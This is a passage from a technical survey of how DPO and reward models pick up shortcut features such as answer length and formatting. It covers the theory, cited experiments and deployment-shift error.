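This formula does not rely on a linear approximation. The weight on length is positive exactly when labels are wrong more often in conflict pairs than in agreement pairs, even if both error rates are far below one half. With error rates of 10% in agreement pairs and 30% in conflict pairs, $\beta\tilde\theta$ is 1.52 for accuracy and 0.67 for length. The policy still ranks both kinds of pair correctly, so its shortcut gap on these pairs is zero. But if one answer in a deployment pair is one unit more accurate and three units shorter than the other, its margin is 1.52 − 3 × 0.67, or about −0.5, and the policy ranks the less accurate answer first.

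Selecting pairs after labelling can create the same imbalance. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random in both kinds of pair, which gives length no weight. A developer who distrusts short winners then drops half of the pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. The remaining data look like this.

| | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pairs | 640 of 640 | 80 of 160 | 11% |
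| Conflict pairs | 80 of 160 | 40 of 40 | 33% |

The filter raises the shortcut weight $\beta\tilde\theta_s$ from 0 to log 2, about 0.69, even though no rater favoured length. The weight on accuracy stays at log 4, about 1.39. Choosing pairs before anyone labels them would not have this effect in the ideal case, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would change together. The OLMo 3 pairs, in which the larger model's answer always won, are further from the ideal case. With those pairs, DPO can put weight on a difference in style between the two models if it is larger than their difference in quality predicts.

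Training can also stop before the weights settle. In the ideal example, with mean differences of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.1 for length, the first update gives length half as much weight as accuracy. If training continues in small steps, the weight on length peaks at about 0.77, when the weight on accuracy is 2.46. It then falls back to zero as the weight on accuracy approaches 4. A short DPO run could end near the peak. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it keeps the policy from reaching the solution that relies on quality alone.

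### How Moya and colleagues generated their data

The theory assumes that shortcuts do not sway raters, so the shortcut entries of $\theta^\dagger$ are zero. If the labels also follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent quality, this is the ideal case in which the channels cancel. However, Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry raters and depends only on the statistics of feature differences.

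Their simulations with log-linear policies use several labelling rules. The main synthetic data have five quality features and five shortcuts, and the appendix describes labels that depend on the full feature difference, including the shortcuts. Simulated raters who label this way are swayed by shortcuts, so a nonzero shortcut weight is expected whether or not the features are correlated.

In a further experiment, Moya and colleagues separated three cases. They used 10,000 pairs, β = 0.5 and 15,000 updates in each run, and repeated it with 30 random seeds.

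| How the feature differences and labels arose | What happened to the shortcut weights |
|---|---|
| Differences drawn directly with a nonzero mean, with no simulated rater | They rose towards the predicted value |
| Independent features, raters who respond to quality and shortcuts | They exceeded the simple prediction but matched one corrected for large margins |
| Correlated features, raters who respond only to quality | They overshot, drifted downward and ended above the prediction |

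The middle row needs the correction because the sigmoid flattens as margins grow. Each pair then opposes a growing weight less strongly, so the weights settle at larger values than the straight line predicts.

The last row comes closest to the ideal case. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining shortcut weight to margins that had grown beyond the local regime. The cancellation argument also predicts the rise and fall in an unfinished run, and a finite sample would leave some weight by chance. This experiment therefore does not show that correlation alone produces a lasting shortcut.

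Their simulation of deployment error is harder to reconcile with the cancellation. According to the listed settings, the labels depend only on quality features, and their correlation of 0.75 with the shortcuts changes sign at deployment. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy after the flip levelled off just below chance. A policy free to fit such labels would end up with no weight on the shortcuts, so the flip would not reduce its accuracy. The settings also cap the size of $\tilde\theta$ at 1, which could keep the policy from reaching that solution. But the cap alone would not obviously push accuracy below chance, so other details of the simulation probably matter too. A later section covers their tests on neural networks and a language model.

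### What a shift does to the margin

Once the weights are known, the cost of a distribution shift can be calculated. The average margin of the better answer over the worse one is $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\mu$, now with $\mu$ taken from the pairs seen at deployment. With the weights 3.33 and 1.33, it is

$$0.1\,(3.33\times 0.2 + 1.33\times 0.15)\approx 0.087$$

if deployment resembles training. If better answers are instead shorter by 0.15 on average, the shortcut's contribution changes sign and the average margin falls to about 0.047. Accuracy contributes 0.067 in both cases, and length adds or subtracts 0.020.

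The average margin in this example is positive, at 0.047. If better answers kept their 0.2 lead in accuracy, they would have to be shorter by 0.5 on average for the margin to reach zero. Individual pairs can fail much sooner, because the average margin is small compared with the variation between pairs.

A shortcut also does some harm when it merely stops being informative. If better and worse answers have the same average length at deployment, length no longer favours either, but random differences in length still move the margins up and down. In an example from Moya and colleagues, a policy trained on code in which correct solutions were verbose would underrate concise correct solutions on a balanced mix.

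### The error that more data does not remove

In a summary for lay readers, Moya and colleagues write that more training data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. The argument behind this starts by dividing a policy's error at deployment into two parts. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average of $\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ over deployment pairs, so that higher values are better. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights learned from $n$ training pairs, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\theta_Q^\star$ the best weights for deployment. Then

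$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The estimation part comes from the limited sample. In the two-feature example, 18,000 pairs would give the weight on length a standard error of about 0.17, and four times as many pairs would halve that error. But with more pairs, the estimate would converge to about 1.33, not to zero. The shift part does not contain $n$, so it does not shrink as the training set grows.

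The next table compares the gains in $J$ of three policies over the untrained policy in the same example, using a quadratic approximation to the loss. "Reversed" means that every difference in length changes sign, so the cross moment also becomes −0.5.

| Policy | Weights on accuracy and length | Gain on the training mix | Gain on the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with unlimited data | 3.33, 1.33 | 0.0217 | 0.0128 |
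| Accuracy only | 4, 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Best for the reversed mix | 3.33, −1.33 | 0.0128 | 0.0217 |

DPO learns to use length because doing so slightly improves the loss on the training mix. After the reversal, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by 0.0089, which is the shift part of its error. The accuracy-only policy also falls short, by 0.0017, because the best policy for the reversed mix penalises length. The shift part therefore measures the distance from a policy tailored to deployment, and the shortcut causes only some of that distance.

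Moya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the estimation part. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no larger than

$$G_Q\,\Gamma_n + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\Gamma_n^2, \qquad \Gamma_n = 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

$d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the cap on the size of $\tilde\theta$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a small penalty on large weights. $G_Q$ measures how steeply the deployment objective changes at $\theta_{\text{train}}$, and $\kappa$ measures how much more the features vary at deployment than in training. With the settings used in the simulation of deployment error (ten features, β = 1, $\delta$ = 0.05, $B$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.0001), $\Gamma_n$ falls from about 0.73 at 200 pairs to 0.056 at 50,000.

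The theorem assumes that feature differences and weights are bounded, and that margins are small at deployment as well as in training. The constant $\kappa$ must also be finite and moderate, or the limit becomes useless. This condition fails when deployment answers vary strongly in a way that training answers hardly did, for instance if a desk trained on plain text starts to receive heavily formatted replies. The full proof also assumes that $\hat\theta$ lies within $\Gamma_n$ of $\theta_{\text{train}}$. Moya and colleagues take this from earlier work on similar estimators and don't prove it for their own case.

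These assumptions matter less for the central claim than the theorem's length suggests, because an upper bound cannot show that any error remains. The lasting error follows from the division into two parts, which is simple arithmetic, and from $\hat\theta$ approaching $\theta_{\text{train}}$ as data accumulate. Its size depends on $\theta_{\text{train}}$, which in the ideal case puts no weight on the shortcut. Moya and colleagues call the shift part irreducible, but this is true only when the added pairs come from the same source. Other kinds of pairs, such as ties, change $\theta_{\text{train}}$ itself, and a later section covers how well that works.

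### A shorter argument from recommendation systems

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, make a similar argument about language models that recommend products. In their data, the chosen item might be one a user clicked on and the rejected item one the user ignored. The shortcut comes from an "environment" $E$, an outside circumstance that affects both the data and the choices. During a COVID-19 lockdown, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together, so a model could wrongly conclude that interest in one implies interest in the other.

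Their proposition requires only that the environmental feature appear more often with chosen items than with rejected ones:

$$p_{\text{train}}(E\mid y_w) > p_{\text{train}}(E\mid y_l).$$

They conclude that DPO tends to learn the feature and its weight $w_E$ grows as training proceeds. For a feature that is either present or absent, the proposition's condition means a positive mean difference, so it covers only the mean-bias channel. It explains the first update but not the weight's final value. The ideal two-feature example meets an equivalent condition because chosen answers are longer by 0.1 on average, but the weight rises and then returns to zero. The correlation between quality and the shortcut brings it back down, and the proposition's condition doesn't include that correlation.

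Their limit on the error at deployment has a familiar form:

$$\text{error} \le 2C\,|w_E|\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p_{\text{train}}(E\mid x),\,p_{\text{test}}(E\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$C$ is a constant, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If popular products made up 70% of the relevant cases in training and 40% at deployment, the distance would be 0.3 and the limit would be $0.6\,C\,|w_E|$.

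In Zhao and colleagues' formula, as in Moya and colleagues' theory, the harm depends on the shortcut's weight multiplied by the size of the shift. But Zhao and colleagues' formula leaves out the shift's direction. If popular products rose from 70% to 100% of cases, the limit would be the same as if they fell to 40%, although a model that favours popular products might do better after the rise. Moya and colleagues' first-order formula keeps the sign, so it distinguishes shifts that hurt the policy from shifts that help it.

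## Which cues does DPO learn most readily, and is a separate reward model safer?

The linear theory assumed a fixed list of features. A language model has no such list, and the features it learns to reward depend partly on the formula that turns its outputs into a score. RLHF and DPO use different formulas, even when they train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

The separate scoring model in RLHF is called an explicit reward model. It is usually a language model with a new last layer. The network reads the prompt and the whole answer and produces a vector $h_{x,y}$, called a hidden representation. A list of weights $u$ then turns the vector into one number:

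$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}.$$

DPO's implicit reward is instead a sum over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. *Se-DPO* (2026), a study of how much each token contributes, starts from this breakdown:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. If training raises the log-probability of every bullet marker by 0.5 and β is 0.1, ten bullets add 0.5 to an answer's reward, whatever text follows them. The whole margin in the late-order example was 0.6.

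### The gap in ranking accuracy

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate, explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training collection, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so neither had a clear lead. On pairs from other collections, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across five settings with a distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

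In one of the exceptions, a Gemma-2B model was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Its implicit reward ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection labelled by GPT-4, slightly more accurately than a separate reward model did (67.0% against 66.2%). Lin and colleagues measured accuracy against each collection's own labels, so a reward that shared the judges' preference for long answers would have scored well.

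### Ranking an answer without being able to write it

The gap may exist because DPO's task is harder. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good answer, while DPO also raises the policy's probability of writing it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows a fast general method for finding one.

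They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 pairs. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Yet the same DPO-trained models produced no correct cycles when they had to write one for each training and test network.

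This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability, not the probability itself. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer ahead by a given margin without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a corresponding factor. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.6 corresponds to a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400. If the reference policy wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy might still do so only about 400 times in a billion.

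The policy can also keep giving the rejected answer a higher probability after DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves them to −57 and −53. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is now +0.6 in favor of the chosen answer, but the rejected answer is still more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that DPO has to push the loss very low to reverse a strong initial preference. In this example, the chosen answer becomes more likely only once the loss for the pair falls below 0.31. If the reference policy's log-probabilities had differed by 50 instead of 10, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

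### Why a paraphrase may not benefit

Razin and colleagues trace the accuracy gap to tokens. They calculate how one small training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the calculation simple, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

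The new answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Hidden representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should also get a higher reward, even if the two share no words.

For the implicit reward, the calculation compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. The chosen answer contributes

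$$\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\rho_{k,m}\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\; h_{x,y_{w,<m}}\big\rangle,$$

and the contribution of the rejected answer has the same form with a minus sign. The coefficient $\rho_{k,m}$ depends on which two tokens it compares. It is positive when they are the same token. When they differ it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. The reason is that the probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so a model that becomes more likely to write "yes" has less probability left for "sure".

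Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and a training step uses "yes" as the chosen answer and "no" as the rejected one. Suppose the explicit reward model represents each answer only by a number for how strongly the answer agrees. The table shows how the rewards change. Each kind of reward has its own arbitrary unit.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward | Agreement score | Change in explicit reward |
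|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.6 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| No | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Both rewards score "yes" further above "no" than before. The explicit reward also scores "sure" above "never", although neither word appeared in the training pair. The implicit reward for both words falls by the same amount, so the margin between them stays the same.

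Razin and colleagues prove that this remains true throughout training if the training answers are single tokens and the representations stay fixed. The implicit margin between two tokens that never appeared as training answers stays at zero, which they count as 50% accuracy. Under the same conditions, an explicit reward model eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin separator of the training pairs would. How much this helps depends on the representations. If they separated the training pairs mainly by length, the explicit reward model would also favor length in new answers.

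### What happened when the wording changed

Razin and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which every layer of the model could change. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each chosen answer agreed in one of four fixed wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and each rejected answer disagreed in one of four others. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the answers were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit reward still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

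That is far worse than guessing, whereas the theorem for single tokens predicts 50%. Words shared between the templates may explain part of the difference. Two of the four rejected wordings in training began with "My", and so did both of the new agreeing wordings. If training made that opening less likely, it would also have made the correct answers less likely. The opening would still be a token-level cue, but the exact score would depend on which templates the researchers wrote.

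The larger experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. For the tests of wording, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in new UltraFeedback pairs or translated them into French or Spanish. The maths and code pairs came from the public test collections RewardBench and RewardMATH.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
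| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one on all the UltraFeedback tests, and as well or better on maths and code. But on UltraFeedback it was already 10.6 points behind with the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit one and 6.7 for the implicit one, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. The UltraFeedback results therefore show that the implicit reward is less accurate on chat, but not that it loses more accuracy when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues reply that even the original test involves a change of wording, because new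 answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words.

A second experiment by Razin and colleagues supports their explanation better. After training on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, both the explicit and implicit rewards scored 97% on new pairs from the same collection. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which they classify as a change of wording, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. They also tested two other explanations for the gap on one 8-billion-parameter model. The gap remained when the implicit reward left out the reference policy, and when the explicit reward used the representations of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last.

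The implicit reward's advantage on maths and code may not be general. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Razin and colleagues went through 2,000 pairs five times, until both rewards fitted more than 99% of them, while Lin and colleagues went through collections of 22,000 to 340,000 pairs once or twice. This difference in training could explain the opposite results, and also why only Razin and colleagues found a large gap on new pairs from the training collection.

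### Preferences that are easy to tell apart come first

How quickly DPO learns a preference also matters, since many training runs are short. Im and Li (2024) studied this in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, using the same kind of yes-or-no persona statements as in their work on label noise. They define a persona's "distinguishability" as the distance between the average embeddings of the statements that fit it and those that don't.

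Their first theorem limits how far DPO can move the weights $W$ of the model's last layer in $t$ steps. If the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and the two averages are a distance $d^{\Delta}$ apart, then with high probability

$$\|W(t)-W(0)\| \le 6\,\beta'\,\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta-\frac12},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta' = \beta\sqrt d$. The limit grows in proportion to the distance between the averages. An upper limit alone can't show that distinguishable preferences are learnt faster, but a second theorem adds a minimum rate of improvement that also grows with the distance. It requires the embeddings in each group to vary little and covers only the early part of training.

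When DPO trains on several personas together, the first update follows the average of their difference vectors, and each persona's benefit depends on the dot product of that average with its own vector. If two personas have vectors at right angles and one vector is three times as long as the other, the first update helps the more distinguishable persona, the one with the longer vector, nine times as much. This is because the vector's length affects both the average and the dot product.

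In Im and Li's experiments with Llama-2-7B, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable of five personas, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". The order was similar whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model, and the pattern was the same for Mistral-7B. When they trained Llama-2-7B on two personas at once, the one with the higher predicted priority improved faster, and its lead was larger when the predicted priorities were further apart.

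### A visible shortcut and a subtle quality

These experiments suggest that DPO would learn a visible shortcut before a subtle quality, but they did not test this directly. Im and Li compared personas with separate sets of statements, not two features competing within the same answers, and their models answered only yes or no. The inference also assumes that, in the model's representations, chosen and rejected answers are more clearly separated by length or formatting than by accuracy. That is plausible for a support-desk model that cannot look up orders.

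The linear theory also gives a reason to expect this order, because the correlations that can reduce the weight on a shortcut affect training only after the first update. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, describes a similar order in neural networks more generally, with differences between class averages learned before correlations. The paper also cautions that networks may simply favour patterns that occur often in the data.

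More data may help if the intended quality predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a form of data compression. In their theory, a learner switches to a more complex feature only when its better predictions save more bits than the feature adds to the description. In the 1,000 correctly labelled support pairs, length predicts 80% of the labels. Encoding the labels takes about 0.72 bits per pair using length alone, and none using accuracy. The learner would therefore switch to accuracy only if describing it took fewer than 722 extra bits with 1,000 pairs, or 7,220 with 10,000. When all the conflict labels are wrong, length predicts every label, so no amount of data would lead the learner to switch. The theory concerns supervised learning in general, and these figures can't predict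 when a particular DPO run would change features.

Recent experiments with DPO fit the inference without testing it directly. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs built like those for OLMo 3, in which the answer from the larger of two fixed models is always labeled as preferred. If the larger model used headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, headings alone would predict 75% of the labels, according to their formula. Policies trained on such pairs reached higher reward accuracy than policies trained on answers from many models. But when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on such pairs, its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points, whereas it rose by 4.8 points with the original data from many models. They attribute the difference to stylistic shortcuts, though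 they did not measure which features the policy learned first.

Quality can be an easy cue for DPO to learn. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examined pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset that were easy or hard for DPO to learn. In the easy pairs, the chosen answer was generally unambiguously better, while the hard pairs were substantially longer.

### What a separate reward model changes

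Lin and colleagues also tested how the choice of reward affects written answers, using repeated rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. In each round the policy wrote eight answers to every prompt, a reward selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The explicit reward did better, but the test covered only one small model and one benchmark.

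Explicit reward models also learn shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with answer length before further training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, an ordinary reward model ranked 87.6% of the easy pairs correctly, where style favours the better answer, but only 42.0% of the hard pairs, where style favours the worse one. This report would call that a shortcut gap of about 46 percentage points.

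Scoring a hidden representation also doesn't guarantee stable rankings under paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the accuracy of explicit reward models fell sharply, in many cases to below chance, when researchers reworded or otherwise altered the inputs. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences remained stable under paraphrasing on its own test of whether answers meet a particular user's requirements. The advantage that Razin and colleagues found is therefore relative to DPO's implicit reward, and its size depends on the model and the test.

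A practical advantage of RLHF's separate reward model is that developers can test it, and perhaps correct it, before training a policy on its scores. The policy may still exploit any errors that remain. With DPO, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, the implicit reward exists only after training, and the trained policy is already the best policy for that reward under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By the time anyone can measure a shortcut in the implicit reward, the policy has already learned it.

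## What happened when researchers planted a shortcut?

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know which feature it is and which answers are really better, while nobody knows either for certain in ordinary preference data. The two main experiments of this kind with DPO seem to conflict. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, found that DPO policies scored almost the same whether the planted pattern affected 10% or 90% of the training data. Moya and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy fell from 92% to 64% when the planted correlation reversed after training.

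### Nine training sets from Scale AI

Shuieh and colleagues used three tasks. In the maths task, the model solves school word problems and a program checks the final number. In the document task, it answers a question about a passage, and GPT-4o mini judges whether the answer is correct. In the instruction task, it writes text under constraints, such as a maximum sentence length, and a program checks whether the text obeys them.

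Researchers built nine training sets, each with one planted pattern, and made a 10% and a 90% version of each. Some patterns involve what they call "feature ambiguity", in which the affected chosen answers contain an unnecessary feature, such as a date, that the rejected answers lack. The others involve what they call "distributional narrowness", in which the affected data cover only a small part of the task, such as maths problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5.

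The researchers trained instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on every version using three methods, producing 162 models. Besides DPO, they used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones, and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers, each marked good or bad.

KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, $r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Instead of comparing an answer with its rival, it compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on average. With equal weight on good and bad answers, as in this study, the loss is

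$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\ \text{for a good answer}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes. The number before each arrow is for 10% affected data and the number after it is for 90%.

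| Training set | Affected chosen answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, common words | Contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, restricted range | Have a result from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, common words | Contain a keyword such as "was" | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
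| Documents, date | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, late answer | Come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents, omission | Are all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, word limit | End every sentence with a special word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions, banned word | Avoid one word and end with another | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
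| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | Are restricted to three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO did best relative to supervised fine-tuning in maths. With 10% of the data affected, it led by more than 20 points on both maths sets, and its scores changed by less than a point when that share rose to 90%. Supervised fine-tuning improved by 10.5 points on the restricted-range set as the share rose, which Shuieh and colleagues report but do not explain.

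On document questions, DPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by 9 to 16 points when 10% of the training examples contained the planted pattern. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that copying whole answers teaches a model to use the passage, while preference methods may overemphasise any token pattern that goes with correctness. But DPO's accuracy barely changed as the planted patterns became more common, and it should have dropped if they had caused the deficit. Supervised fine-tuning's accuracy fell by 12 points with late answers and 36 with omission, leaving it 18 points behind DPO at 90% omission. The omission drop makes sense because supervised fine-tuning copies the chosen answers, and nearly all of them were "no answer".

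DPO often performed no worse with more affected data. Its average rose slightly on four of the nine sets and never fell by more than 3 points. Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The maths scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. If so, a single score would have a standard error of about 2 points.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. On the omission set, DPO's accuracy fell from 31.3% to 25.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model but hardly changed for the other two. With the banned word, the smallest model scored 34.0% and 31.7%, while the largest scored almost zero both times. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The word-limit and banned-word sets can't show whether this is true, because most scores there were too low to fall much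 further.

### Did these policies learn the shortcut?

The 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored between 33.3% and 34.9% in all eight document runs, whatever the planted pattern and however much of the data it affected. It scored between 85.4% and 86.8% in the four maths runs. These steady scores don't show that the policies ignored the planted patterns, because the policies may have changed very little during training. Model size affected accuracy far more than the choice of training set did.

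The training settings make this plausible. DPO went through the data once, in batches of 512, at a learning rate of 0.000003. Supervised fine-tuning went through it three times, at a learning rate about seven times as high. The maths problems came from GSM8K, which has roughly 7,500 training problems. If a maths set had one pair for each of them, DPO would have made only about 15 updates. The results don't include scores for the Llama models before this training, which would show how much DPO had changed them.

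A policy could also learn some of these patterns without losing accuracy. Almost any written solution to a maths problem contains "the" or "in", so a policy that learned to favour those words could still solve problems normally. Similarly, a policy that learned to add dates could still answer questions correctly. One published example uses an older passage that says the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez had raced for Honda since 2013. If a test question asked which team he rode for, the policy might write "Honda, since 2013", and a judge of correctness should accept it. The test would miss the shortcut because it measures only whether the answer is right.

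The question in that published example asks when Márquez made his world championship debut, so the chosen answer has to include a date. The rejected answer, that he is the youngest Spanish rider to take a pole position or a podium, doesn't address the question. Preferring the date here is part of preferring the correct answer. It would be a shortcut only if the policy also preferred dates in answers to questions that don't ask for one.

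The two solutions in the published maths example also differ clearly in quality. The problem is about baseball cards, with an extra instruction to divide the result by 20 so that the answer falls in the restricted range. Both solutions reach 20 cards, but the chosen one divides to get 1, while the rejected one ends with a statement that a division is needed. A policy trained with DPO can learn from this pair to finish the calculation, which helps whatever the size of the answer.

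### A small network that ranked below chance

Moya and colleagues tested shortcuts more directly by reversing them. They began with a small neural network trained on artificial data. Each simulated answer had a hidden quality $q$, drawn from a bell curve. Ten quality features were noisy measurements of $q$, and additional shortcut features also followed $q$ during training. A fixed random network then mixed all the features, so the model couldn't read quality and shortcuts from separate inputs. Simulated raters chose between answers based on $q$ alone, with some random disagreement.

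Moya and colleagues trained a three-layer network to score each answer, using a DPO-style loss and eight passes through 50,000 pairs. They tested it on 30,000 pairs and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The network had no reference policy and generated no text, so it was closer to the explicit reward models in the last section than to a language model trained with DPO.

The shortcut gap was about 70 percentage points. When the test reversed the correlation between quality and the shortcuts, accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If that test consisted mostly of conflict pairs, the network must have ranked about 95% of agreement pairs correctly. Accuracy on the reversed test stayed roughly flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

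The experiment's settings may explain why the network relied so heavily on shortcuts. Each quality feature had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the spread of $q$ itself. Averaging all ten would reduce the noise to about 0.32. One shortcut appears to have been six times $q$ plus noise of 0.15, which measures $q$ to within 0.025. During training, this shortcut was about a dozen times as precise as all the quality features together. As in the linear theory, a policy that measures quality imperfectly gains from using a shortcut that supplies the missing information. The experiment shows how badly this can turn out, but its shortcut was unusually informative.

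### Choosing between two hotels

In the experiment with a language model, each prompt described a traveller's needs and two invented hotels, A and B, and asked which was the better choice. A formula calculated each hotel's utility from its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. The label always favoured the hotel with the higher utility, so none of the labels was wrong.

Seven other attributes served as shortcuts: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, these attributes tracked a hotel's utility with a correlation strength of 0.99, so hotels with higher utility had, for example, newer buildings and larger lobbies. One test set kept this relationship, another removed it, and a third reversed it, so that hotels with higher utility had older buildings and smaller lobbies.

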